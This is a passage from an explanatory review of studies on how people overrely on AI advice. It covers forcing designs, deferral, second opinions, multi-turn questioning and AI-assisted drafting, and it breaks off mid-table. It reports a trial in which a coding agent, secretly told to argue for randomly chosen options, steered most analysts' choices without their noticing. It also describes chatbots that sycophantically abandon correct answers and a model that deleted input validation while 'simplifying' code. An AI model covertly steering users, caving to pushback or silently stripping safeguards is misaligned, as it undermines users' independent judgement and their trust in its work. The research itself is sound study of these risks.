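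Such alerts mainly protect patients from the radiologist's mistakes, and the radiologist still has to judge when an alert is wrong. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. Some of those rejections will have spared healthy women unnecessary tests, while others may have delayed a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to tell them apart.

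## Adding delay, partial help or help on request

Cognitive forcing designs can make people wait for the AI's answer or ask for it, and other designs show only part of it. Most of these designs take extra time, and several reduce overreliance without making final decisions more accurate.

### Three ways to hold back an answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggested that explanations had done little to stop people following wrong AI advice because checking an explanation takes effort. People may instead form a general opinion of the AI and apply it to every case. Hospitals already tried to interrupt such habits with checklists and diagnostic time-outs, and the researchers adapted this idea to AI advice.

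They showed 199 people photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient and suggested replacing another one. Three designs held back its answer:

- **On request:** participants clicked a button if they wanted to see the suggestion.
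- **Update:** they answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

In two comparison designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of these designs also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. Some participants had no AI for part of the experiment.

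| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Both choices right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

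The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI by 16 percentage points for the first choice (p = 0.003). For the two choices together, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but this drop was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people with no AI still did much better than people using any of the designs.

Overall accuracy barely changed, so the forcing designs must have led participants to get more of the other meals wrong. The averages imply that when the AI was right, the share of participants who removed the right ingredient fell from about 72% to 67%. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so their experiment cannot show whether a delay works better than a button.

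According to the abstract, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. This refers to a correlation in which participants who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On average, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also gave them lower ratings for liking (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78) and trust (3.72, compared with 3.91), but these two differences could be due to chance.

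The researchers also measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. Among the higher-scoring half of participants, overreliance on the first choice fell from 77% to 57%. Among the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the designs mainly helped people who enjoyed thinking. However, when the AI was wrong, the share who removed the right ingredient rose by 21 points in the first group and 17 in the second, so the benefits may have been more equal than they conclude. The higher-scoring group was also the only one that liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less. A company that chose between designs by user ratings could therefore reject one that helped the staff who most enjoy thinking.

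Later findings have been less encouraging. The experiments on answering first gave conflicting results, and *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, notes that some studies found forcing steps could make automation bias worse.

### Letting people ask

Kokje and colleagues tested help on request separately. In one of their face-matching experiments, 80 people judged 160 pairs of faces. For half of the pairs, the AI's answer appeared beside the faces. For the other half, participants had to press a key to see it, and they did so on only 27% of those pairs.

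Overall accuracy was about the same whether the AI's answer appeared automatically or people had to ask for it. When they had to ask, people did slightly worse on cases the AI got right (p = 0.049) and somewhat better on cases it got wrong, though the latter difference was not significant. Participants agreed with the AI more often when they had asked for its answer than when it appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask when they are unsure, and someone who is unsure has little basis for rejecting the AI's answer.

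In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but saw its rating of how similar the two faces were only if they asked. They asked in 12% of cases where the verdict was right and 20% where it was wrong. People who asked for the rating were less likely to follow the AI, probably because they already doubted the verdict. But they often doubted right verdicts too, and were less accurate overall.

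In this experiment, such requests would have given an employer only a weak warning that the AI had made a mistake. About 12% of the verdicts that people queried were wrong, compared with 7.5% of all verdicts, and people did not query most of the wrong verdicts.

### Showing advice only after a disagreement

Kokje and colleagues' human-first experiment, described earlier, used this design. Only about 15% of pairs produced a disagreement, so interruptions were limited, but the design did not correct shared mistakes.

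Selecting cases this way makes the advice less reliable. The AI was right on 92.5% of all pairs, but participants disagreed with it on 11% of the pairs it got right and 74% of those it got wrong, so about 36% of the advice they saw was wrong. A border officer who had read that the software was 92.5% accurate would trust this advice far too much.

Participants handled these disagreements fairly well, switching to the AI's answer in 59% of cases where it was right and 16% of cases where it was wrong. They were more confident after rejecting wrong advice than after accepting right advice. A designer using this arrangement should tell reviewers how often the AI is right when it disagrees with them, because its overall accuracy would mislead them.

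### Working against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure with puzzles about sick aliens. Participants chose a medicine for each alien based on its symptoms and a set of rules. Some saw the AI's answer immediately, some saw it after answering, some had no AI, and some had a random mix of the three.

In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure worked faster and overrelied on the AI more when they saw its answer immediately than in the other arrangements. This difference did not appear among people without time pressure. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the researchers added or removed a timer every five minutes. Once participants had worked under pressure, they mostly kept behaving the same way without it. If this also happens in offices, relaxing a deadline after a busy week may not make reviewers careful again.

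Withholding the AI's answer on some cases could also increase overreliance on the others. Without time pressure, people who received the random mix overrelied more on immediate answers than people who saw every answer immediately. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. They found no significant scarcity effect under time pressure, when people were already relying heavily on immediate answers.

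Participants who overrelied more on the AI in the first half of the experiment also tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed arrangement, only those who overrelied less were more accurate than both the AI alone and people without AI. The researchers suggest making only people who overrely more answer first. An employer would need enough known AI errors to identify them.

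### Breaking a case into smaller parts

Another approach is to let people check the steps behind an answer. The 233 participants in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* judged claims that contained several facts. One claim said that the General Agreement on Trade in Services was a treaty extending the trading system to services and that every member of the World Trade Organization had joined it. In the stepwise version, participants checked three facts separately, using documents the AI had retrieved.

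Checking the steps did not improve accuracy or reliance overall, but it helped when the AI's advice was misleading. Participants who did this also relied less on the AI and became less confident after seeing its advice, which could lead them to reject right answers. The researchers then asked some participants to consider how useful each document was. Accuracy and reliance got worse, which the researchers attribute to the extra mental effort. Adding more checks may therefore undo the benefit of the first ones.

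In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people only parts of the questions on which an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. The model divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks and answered them all. People also answered the subtasks on which the model's confidence was below 80%, about one in five. The model then combined the answers.

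Hiding the model's answers could have prevented anchoring, but Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they hid them. They write that participants saw the answers when they describe the method, but that participants did not see them when they discuss the results. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about whether hiding the answers helps.

The results also depended on the kind of question. On factual questions that required searching, accuracy was 10 points higher than when people worked alone. It was 25 points higher on questions about long texts, but 42 points lower on difficult science questions. Human judgement probably contributed little to the 25-point gain, because people received only 0.5% of the subtasks for those questions.

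The method did not help people detect deception. The model divided conversations by subject, such as gardening advice, and never created a subtask for checking whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A person can answer every subtask correctly and still miss the problem if the model has left out the important question.

The researchers also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised people's accuracy on the low-confidence questions from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's own accuracy. The gain was 17 points when the model was right and a non-significant 5 points when it was wrong. Participants tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

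### Adding a second opinion

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested whether another person's opinion makes people more critical of an AI's advice. In their first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. Some participants also saw another person's judgements, which agreed with the AI's on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the participant's group.

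The second opinion reduced overreliance in all three groups, especially when the other person often disagreed with the AI. It also increased underreliance, so accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer and became more confident in their correct answers. A second experiment, with 516 people, produced similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

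The quality of the participants' opinions helps explain why accuracy didn't improve. Those who disagreed with the AI on 14 of the 20 reviews must have been wrong on at least 9, since the AI made only five errors. Many participants may also have judged the advice instead of the reviews. The median participant spent 176 seconds on the experiment, which included 20 reviews of nearly 300 words each.

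In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could request a second opinion. Having this option did not make them take longer. Those who used it at least once overrelied less without underrelying more, but only when the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. These participants had chosen to ask, so they may have differed from the control group in other ways.

### Warning physicians about wrong advice

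*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that measured how much harm wrong advice from a language model could do. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

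Half of the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The physicians with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of the harm came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

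The researchers attribute this to automation bias, but it could also be the effect of misinformation, since a physician can check a plausible false claim carefully and still believe it. The trial did not separate these explanations. The physicians given errors received bad advice where their colleagues received good advice, so even those who ignored the errors had less help. Because no group worked without AI, the trial cannot show whether the errors made physicians perform worse than they would have alone.

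*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of a way to reduce the harm. In it, 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw a nudge that reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For each case, the nudge also gave an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

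The physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9). This substantial gain does not show that the nudge made them think harder, because the ratings gave them new information about which recommendations might be wrong. In that respect, the nudge was closer to a second opinion than to a delay. The trial tested both parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The overall score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it cannot show whether physicians caught more errors or whether the warnings led them to reject some good recommendations. The result may also depend on whether the errors were inserted by researchers or made naturally by ChatGPT. Other models may detect inserted errors more easily, because they could make the same natural errors as ChatGPT. A hospital would need to test the lights on natural errors before relying on them.

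### Choosing which cases need help or review

A system can also learn which kind of help to show in each case. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) recorded 142 people prescribing exercise with randomly chosen kinds of help, including explanations without an answer and help on request. An algorithm then learned which kind tended to produce right answers, given the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition.

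In two tests, with 316 and 964 new participants, those who received the help the algorithm selected for accuracy did better than those with any other type of support, and in some cases better than either people or the AI working alone. Selecting help to teach people the task was less successful. A weakness of help on request was that people with a low need for cognition rarely asked for it.

Swaroop and colleagues describe a simpler version by Noti and Chen, whose system showed its predictions of rearrest only when it was more likely than the person to be right. This also improved accuracy. Both approaches require past decisions with known right answers, which many employers lack.

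Other systems keep most cases away from people and send them only those on which the AI is unsure. The effect on accuracy follows from a simple formula:

change in accuracy = share of cases sent × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Sending a model's low-confidence questions to people can lower accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' results, GPT-5-mini got 38% of its low-confidence questions right, but people working alone got only 28%. If these questions made up 12% of the total, sending all of them to people would lower overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

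The researchers therefore tried rules that also considered how confident people were. The best rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. A perfect rule could have reached 77.8%, because people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence predicted poorly which questions these were, and on the deception tasks it did no better than chance.

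Sending selected cases to people worked better in the image-classification experiment described earlier than in Xu and colleagues' study. In that experiment, people alone were only 8 points less accurate than the AI, compared with 19 points in Xu and colleagues' study. An employer considering this design should first test whether its staff are better than the AI on the cases that are difficult for the AI.

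### When the extra time is worthwhile

A rough way to compare delays is to calculate how much time they take for each AI error that people no longer follow:

time per error avoided = extra time per case ÷ (AI's error rate × fall in overreliance)

Suppose a 30-second wait reduces overreliance by 16 percentage points, the average for Buçinca and colleagues' three forcing designs. If the AI is wrong in a quarter of cases, avoiding one error takes 12.5 minutes of waiting. If it is wrong in one case in 20, avoiding one error takes just over an hour. That may be worthwhile for drug doses, but probably not for labelling product photographs. The employer also has to count any correct AI answers that people reject because of the delay.

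If staff already judge every case themselves, showing them the AI's answer only when it differs from theirs adds little work, but it does not catch cases where both make the same mistake. Help on request interrupts people less, but an employer that needs every case checked cannot rely on people to ask for it.

Stepwise checking makes most sense for complicated claims where the AI is likely to mislead people and a reviewer can check each step against evidence. A second opinion is worth the extra time only if the person or system giving it is good at recognising the AI's errors. Sending people only the cases the AI is uncertain about can save a lot of labour even when accuracy barely changes, but then nobody checks the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

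## Reaching a judgement through several turns with an AI

A clerk who can question an AI can check it in a way that accept-or-override designs don't allow. If it rejects an insurance claim, she can ask which document it relied on, and the reply may show that it misread a date. But she may never ask about the part that is wrong, or she may ask and get a convincing defence of it. A recent trial with professional analysts suggests that people often don't ask.

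### Agents with randomly assigned preferences

Herdağdelen and colleagues gave 50 analysts a task that took most of them about an hour, set in a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that some of its members had joined. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to all farms or discontinuing it. The board wanted an increase of about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity.

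The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to make four choices, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. Turner (2026) lists the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*. For each choice, a virtual coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and instructions hidden from the analysts told the agent to make the best honest case for it. The agent could not falsify data, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

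The table gives the share of analysts who chose the option their agent favoured, as reported in 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press account.

| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or in proportion to production | 90% |
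| Method of comparison | Changes before and after joining, or levels adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Farms covered | Those that joined, or the full membership | 81% |

Because a coin flip set the agent's preference, analysts who ignored it would have matched it about half the time. They matched it 86% of the time. The researchers also measured its effect as a difference between two groups:

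effect = share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing option A when the agent favours B

Across the four choices, analysts were on average 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the other (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). The difference would be this large if, for example, 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it and 14% chose it when the agent favoured the other. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of the choices depended on which option the agent favoured, and the analysts would have made the rest the same way either way.

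KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German press account, reports that on 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and the researchers attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option". Analysts could have asked for the other case at any time, but this gave little protection to those who didn't.

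IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese account, reports that the effect did not reliably vary with analysts' experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. With only 50 analysts, the trial could have missed a modest difference between novices and veterans.

### Analysts who had already taken a side

In 38 cases, the analyst expressed a preference before the agent did. The analyst then switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option and 6% of the time when it favoured the same one. Herdağdelen and colleagues report a difference of 53 points (p < 0.001). The coin flip decided whether the agent agreed, so the agent's disagreement caused most of these switches.

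One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before using the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for different options on two of the choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

A switching rate of 60% is far above the veterinary radiologists' 5%. But the analysts got a full argument from an agent that had just written their code, and they knew the agent would need only a few minutes to change course. Either difference could explain some of the gap. The fact that both options were defensible may also have contributed, since an analyst who thinks two methods are about equally good loses little by accepting the agent's choice.

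Stating a preference first may still have reduced the agent's influence a little. It was 53 points in these cases, compared with 72 across all choices. But the analysts decided when to state a preference, and probably did so when they felt strongly. The trial therefore can't show what would happen if an employer made everyone write down a position before opening the agent.

### The final recommendation

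The agent was also randomly assigned to favour either extending or discontinuing the service. When it favoured extending, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing. The estimated effect of 17 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Analysts may also have been more willing to recommend a policy that did not fit their own estimate when the agent favoured it, but the evidence for this was weaker (23 points, p = 0.110).

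Less was left to decide by this stage, because the analyst had an estimate and the board had set a threshold. If the estimate was 6%, an argument for closing the service would have been hard to accept. But each of the four earlier choices could move the estimate by several points, enough to cross the threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those four choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

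The agent could therefore affect the recommendation without arguing for it. A manager who reviewed only the last page would find that it followed correctly from the estimate. She would have to go back to the choice of measure to see that another reasonable analyst could have reached the opposite conclusion. None of these choices was an error, so a review that looked only for errors would miss them. KIberblick makes a similar point about such reviews.

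### How the analysts explained their choices

After finishing, the analysts answered questions about why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to see their conversations with the agent. Most recalled their choices accurately. Although 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

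There is stronger evidence that the analysts followed the agent than that they mistook its ideas for their own, which some headlines treated as proven. The analysts were asked for reasons, and someone persuaded by a good argument would naturally repeat it without saying where she heard it, as an analyst might after learning a better method from a colleague. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

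The written reasons are still poor evidence of independent review. An auditor would find relevant technical arguments in them and, in most cases, no reference to the agent. Asking the analysts how confident they were would not have helped either. On a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (willing to stake their professional reputation), those who followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71, and those who rejected its preference at least once averaged 73. The auditor would need the conversation itself or a note of what the analyst thought before it.

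### How far the trial's results apply

Most commercial agents are not instructed to argue for a randomly chosen side, so the trial probably exaggerates how strongly an ordinary agent would argue. But an agent without such instructions is not neutral, since one that the researchers ran on the same task chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

The trial used coin flips to send different analysts in different directions, but an ordinary agent's consistency would tend to send them all the same way. If ten consultancies used the same agent to evaluate the same farm programme, their reports might agree because of the agent's usual preferences, and a government could easily mistake them for ten independent judgements. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus, including in research on AI safety.

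The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. Late registration matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but it is a reason for more caution about the borderline results on the final recommendation.

The trial also used one task and synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had two years of analysis experience or less. An agronomist with twenty years' experience of farms like these might have had firmer views about how to measure productivity.

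Because both options were always defensible, the trial measured reliance but not overreliance. Participants might have resisted much more if the agent had argued for a plainly wrong method.

The analysts did make real mistakes elsewhere in the work. Reviewers who did not know who had used the agent found serious flaws in the methods or code of 3 of the 50 analyses done with it (6%, 95% confidence interval about 2% to 16%) and 6 of the 11 done without it (55%, interval 28% to 79%). The median times were 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without it. The gap in flaw rates is too large to be mainly chance, but the trial can't show how much of it the agent caused, because the 11 people working without AI had chosen to do so and may have differed in skill, habits or motivation.

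If the agent did prevent many of these flaws, banning it to protect the analysts' independence would give the cooperative conclusions that were more clearly the analysts' own but more often invalid. The cooperative would do better to keep the agent for the code and require the analysts to make the four choices separately.

The researchers suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or present the best argument for each option. Turner recommends putting a similar rule in a coding agent's file of standing instructions, so that the agent points out each choice and explains why a competent analyst might decide differently. Before he signs an analysis, he also wants to know how the alternatives would change its conclusion. This check takes little effort with an agent that can rerun the numbers. It hardly matters who made the four choices if the advisory service clears the threshold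 under all 16 combinations of them, but the board should know if it does so under only seven.

### Hearing the case for both answers

The trial tested none of these suggestions, but *Confirmation bias* reports an earlier experiment that tested one. It gave 192 people two-choice questions chosen to be hard for non-specialists. Participants stated how likely they thought each answer was, talked freely with GPT-4 and then gave new probabilities. Half first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both answers. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

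Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong but gave no overall advantage. As with answering first, a small loss of accuracy on the questions the model got right can cancel a larger gain on those it got wrong, because it was right more often. An argument for the wrong answer can also be persuasive, and participants who knew little about the subject had few ways to tell which argument was wrong.

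That drawback is less serious for an analyst choosing between two defensible methods, because neither argument is false and she may know enough to judge them. Hearing both sides therefore seems better suited to choices like those in the farming trial than to factual questions outside the user's knowledge.

In a second study, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and could check them online. One group also got guidance from the model on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who searches for the terms an AI has used may find pages that support the surrounding facts but don't address the doubtful one. The guidance, which came from the same model that had made the mistakes, gave no overall advantage.

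### Longer conversations and wrong answers

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Participants reported cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information, and the researchers suggested these strategies contributed to the result.

*Confirmation bias* reanalysed the data and found, by contrast, that people who took more than one turn with the model were significantly less likely to answer factual questions correctly. This held in both the original experiment and a repetition of it. It did not hold for reading-comprehension questions, perhaps because a follow-up question about a text can bring out the passage that settles the answer.

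This does not show that extra turns made people wrong. People ask more when a question is hard, and they get hard questions wrong more often. Suppose a second turn raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on easy questions and from 50% to 55% on hard ones. Suppose also that people take a second turn on 10 of 60 easy questions and 30 of 40 hard ones.

| | One turn | More than one turn |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 45 right out of 50 | 9.5 right out of 10 |
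| Hard questions | 5 right out of 10 | 16.5 right out of 30 |
| All questions | 50 out of 60 (83%) | 26 out of 40 (65%) |

The longer conversations look 18 points worse even though every one of them helped. If careful people ask more questions, a company could just as easily make the opposite mistake and wrongly credit the questions for the better work in its longest conversations. Everett and colleagues' trial of clinicians cannot show whether asking more questions improves the work, because the physicians chose how much to question the AI. A fair test would randomly limit some users to one turn and encourage others to ask more, on the same cases.

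The reanalysis weakens the claim that cross-examination explained the good results. People could have done as well by answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. For example, suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, and the model is right 70% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't.

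person alone = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5%

person with the model = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%

The pair does better than either the person or the model alone, even though no one finds a flaw in the model's reasoning. The gain over the model alone is the share of answers the person knows multiplied by the model's error rate, here 0.30 × 0.30, or 9 percentage points. If a better model is right 95% of the time, the gain shrinks to 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5 points. It will be even smaller if the model is more likely to be right on the questions the person knows. A good result with an older model is therefore weak evidence that the same people could supervise its successor.

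### Doubts that end in acceptance

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in the answers of a chatbot based on GPT-4 to see how people would respond. They recruited 77 people from two universities, who used the chatbot to rank survival items for an emergency, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers measured overreliance by how far the misinformation affected the finished work. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses.

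People who overrelied less began by reading the task carefully, checked the chatbot's reply, then worked more independently and often edited what they had pasted. People who overrelied more tended to skip the initial reading, kept returning to the chatbot's answers and copied whole sections. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and asked a follow-up question, but still accepted it.

This last pattern is a problem for anyone who measures how carefully people check an AI's answers by counting the questions in their chat logs. A travel agent might ask a chatbot whether a museum is really open on Mondays, as it had told her, get a yes, and add the museum to the itinerary. Her log would show more checking than that of a colleague who looked at the museum's website without questioning the chatbot. But the colleague would have better evidence, since the chatbot's second reply may come from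 the same mistake as its first.

These patterns are correlations from one laboratory study. Participants were 22 years old on average, and the time limits were tight enough that they needed the chatbot, which probably encouraged copying. Careful reading may have prevented overreliance, or people who already knew more may have had more time to read. Liu and colleagues hope that software could use such signals to intervene while someone is overrelying. That would avoid interrupting everyone, but it could still bother people who copy a correct answer because they have checked it elsewhere.

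*GenAI as a Power Persuader* describes professionals who tried to validate a language model's output by arguing with it, and the model could respond with a stronger case for its answer. A human adviser who argues back at length often has reasons to be sure, but a language model can produce a long, orderly defence of a false claim in seconds, so a detailed reply is very weak evidence that the answer is right. Users learn more by asking for something they can check outside the conversation, such as the page of a contract or the calculation behind a total.

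### When the AI gives way

Language models can also abandon a correct answer because a user doubts it. Liu and colleagues list this "erroneous backtracking" among the chatbot features that make overreliance more likely. It is related to the sycophancy that may have led the AI to echo clinicians' diagnoses in Everett and colleagues' trial. If a model changes its answer whenever the user objects, the change is little evidence of who was right.

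Whether challenging the AI helps depends on how often each kind of switch happens. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, the user challenges some of the AI's answers once, and she accepts whatever it replies. Let p be the AI's initial accuracy. The user challenges a wrong answer with probability d and a right one with probability f. After a challenge, the AI switches away from a wrong answer with probability b and from a right one with probability a. The change in accuracy is:

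gain = (1 − p) × d × b − p × f × a

The first part is the share of all answers that the challenge corrects, and the second is the share that it makes wrong. For example, an AI might be right on 80 of 100 claims. The clerk challenges 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and the AI changes half of the wrong answers she challenges and 15% of the right ones. These numbers are illustrative.

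She challenges 12 of the 20 wrong answers, and the AI corrects 6. She also challenges 16 of the 80 right answers, and the AI changes 2.4 of them to wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 80% to 83.6%. If she challenges every answer, the AI corrects 10 but makes 12 right answers wrong, so accuracy falls by 2 points. Requiring staff to question every answer could therefore reduce accuracy, even with an AI that is more than three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

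| Illustrative case | p | d | f | b | a | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective challenges | 80% | 60% | 20% | 50% | 15% | +3.6 points |
| Every answer challenged | 80% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 15% | −2.0 points |
| AI defends wrong answers more often | 80% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 0 |
| AI switches equally often from right and wrong answers | 80% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 30% | −1.2 points |
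| More accurate AI | 95% | 60% | 20% | 50% | 15% | −1.35 points |
| More accurate AI that gives way less often | 95% | 60% | 20% | 50% | 5% | +0.55 points |

In the third case, a persuasive AI talks the clerk out of most of her justified objections. In the fourth, the AI responds to being challenged, whether or not the objection has merit. A bare "are you sure?" encourages this because it contains no information about the claim. If the clerk quotes the clause that the AI overlooked, she gives it a reason to change its answer that exists only when the answer is wrong. Better challenges therefore increase the gap between b and a, and better judgement about when to challenge increases the gap between d and f.

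With a more accurate AI, the same habits can become harmful because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. The clerk breaks even when:

d ÷ f = (p × a) ÷ ((1 − p) × b)

With the first set of switching rates, if the AI is right 80% of the time, she has to be at least 1.2 times as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 95% of the time, she has to be at least 5.7 times as likely. Few people in the experiments described so far could tell right answers from wrong ones that well.

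More rounds don't remove the problem. If the clerk keeps challenging every answer and the switching rates stay at 15% (a) and 50% (b), accuracy drifts towards b ÷ (a + b), or 77%, wherever it started. An AI that was right 95% of the time would fall to about 83% after one round. Real conversations will not follow this exactly, since an AI that has already defended an answer twice may respond differently the third time.

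The formula also assumes that the clerk accepts the AI's final answer. She can do better if she uses its replies to decide what to look up and then follows the documents. When there are more than two possible answers, b should count only switches to the right one.

An employer can measure a and b before setting a rule. It needs past cases with known answers, which it can give to the AI in new conversations before challenging the AI's answers in the words its staff normally use. It should test weak objections as well as good ones, and repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, because a more accurate version may also be easier or harder to persuade to change its answer. To measure d and f, the employer has to watch staff work on cases where it knows which of the AI's answers are wrong.

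## Drafting and revising text, images and code with an AI

A reviewer checking a letter, a picture or a program has no single answer to accept or reject, so she has to look for several kinds of error. A text may contain a false statement, and a program that otherwise works perfectly may have a security flaw that lets an attacker do something it should prevent. A text can also depart from what the person wanted. For example, a letter that explains a delay may be accurate but still wrong if the sender meant to keep the reason private. A colleague could not recognise that error unless she knew what the sender intended.

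### Errors that a revision removes and adds

People who ask for a revision usually name one thing to change and don't say what should stay the same. If the AI then rewrites the whole text, any sentence can change. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from code. When a user asked a model to "simplify the code", it deleted a function that checked user input before it reached a database. When asked to "optimize performance", it replaced specific error handling with an empty block that silently discarded errors.

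The same thing can happen in a short email. Suppose a theatre manager has moved a performance to Saturday 20 June because an actor is ill, but doesn't want to mention the illness. Customers can ask for a refund until 15 June. She asks an AI to write an email and then to revise it three times.

| Version | Request | Error removed | Error missed | Error added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Write the email | – | – | Gives the date as 21 June; mentions the illness |
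| Revision 1 | Correct the date and make it warmer | Wrong date | Illness | Promises a free drink |
| Revision 2 | Leave out the illness and shorten it | Illness | Free drink | Drops the refund deadline |
| Revision 3 | Remove the drink and put the refund offer first | Free drink | Missing deadline | Gives the date as 21 June again |

The AI made every change the manager requested, but each version contains two errors. If she checks only for the change she requested, she will approve the last version. She would catch both remaining errors by comparing that version with a list of the facts she wrote down at the start.

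A simple formula shows why more revisions may not help:

errors after a revision = errors before × (1 − r) + n

Here r is the share of existing errors that a revision removes, and n is the number it adds. If both stay the same, the number of errors settles at n ÷ r. In the theatre example, r is 0.5 and n is 1, so the email stays at two errors however often she revises it. An email that started with six errors would improve towards two, while one that started with none would get worse. Checking each version against the list increases r, and asking the AI to change only one sentence should reduce n.

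### Having ideas before seeing the AI's

Experiments on timing have mostly measured originality and how people feel about their work. In *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people came up with arguments supporting a health claim, such as the claim that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

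| Result | AI from the start | Own ideas first | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 | d = 0.49 | 0.063 |
| Overlap with the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 | d = 0.75 | 0.006 |
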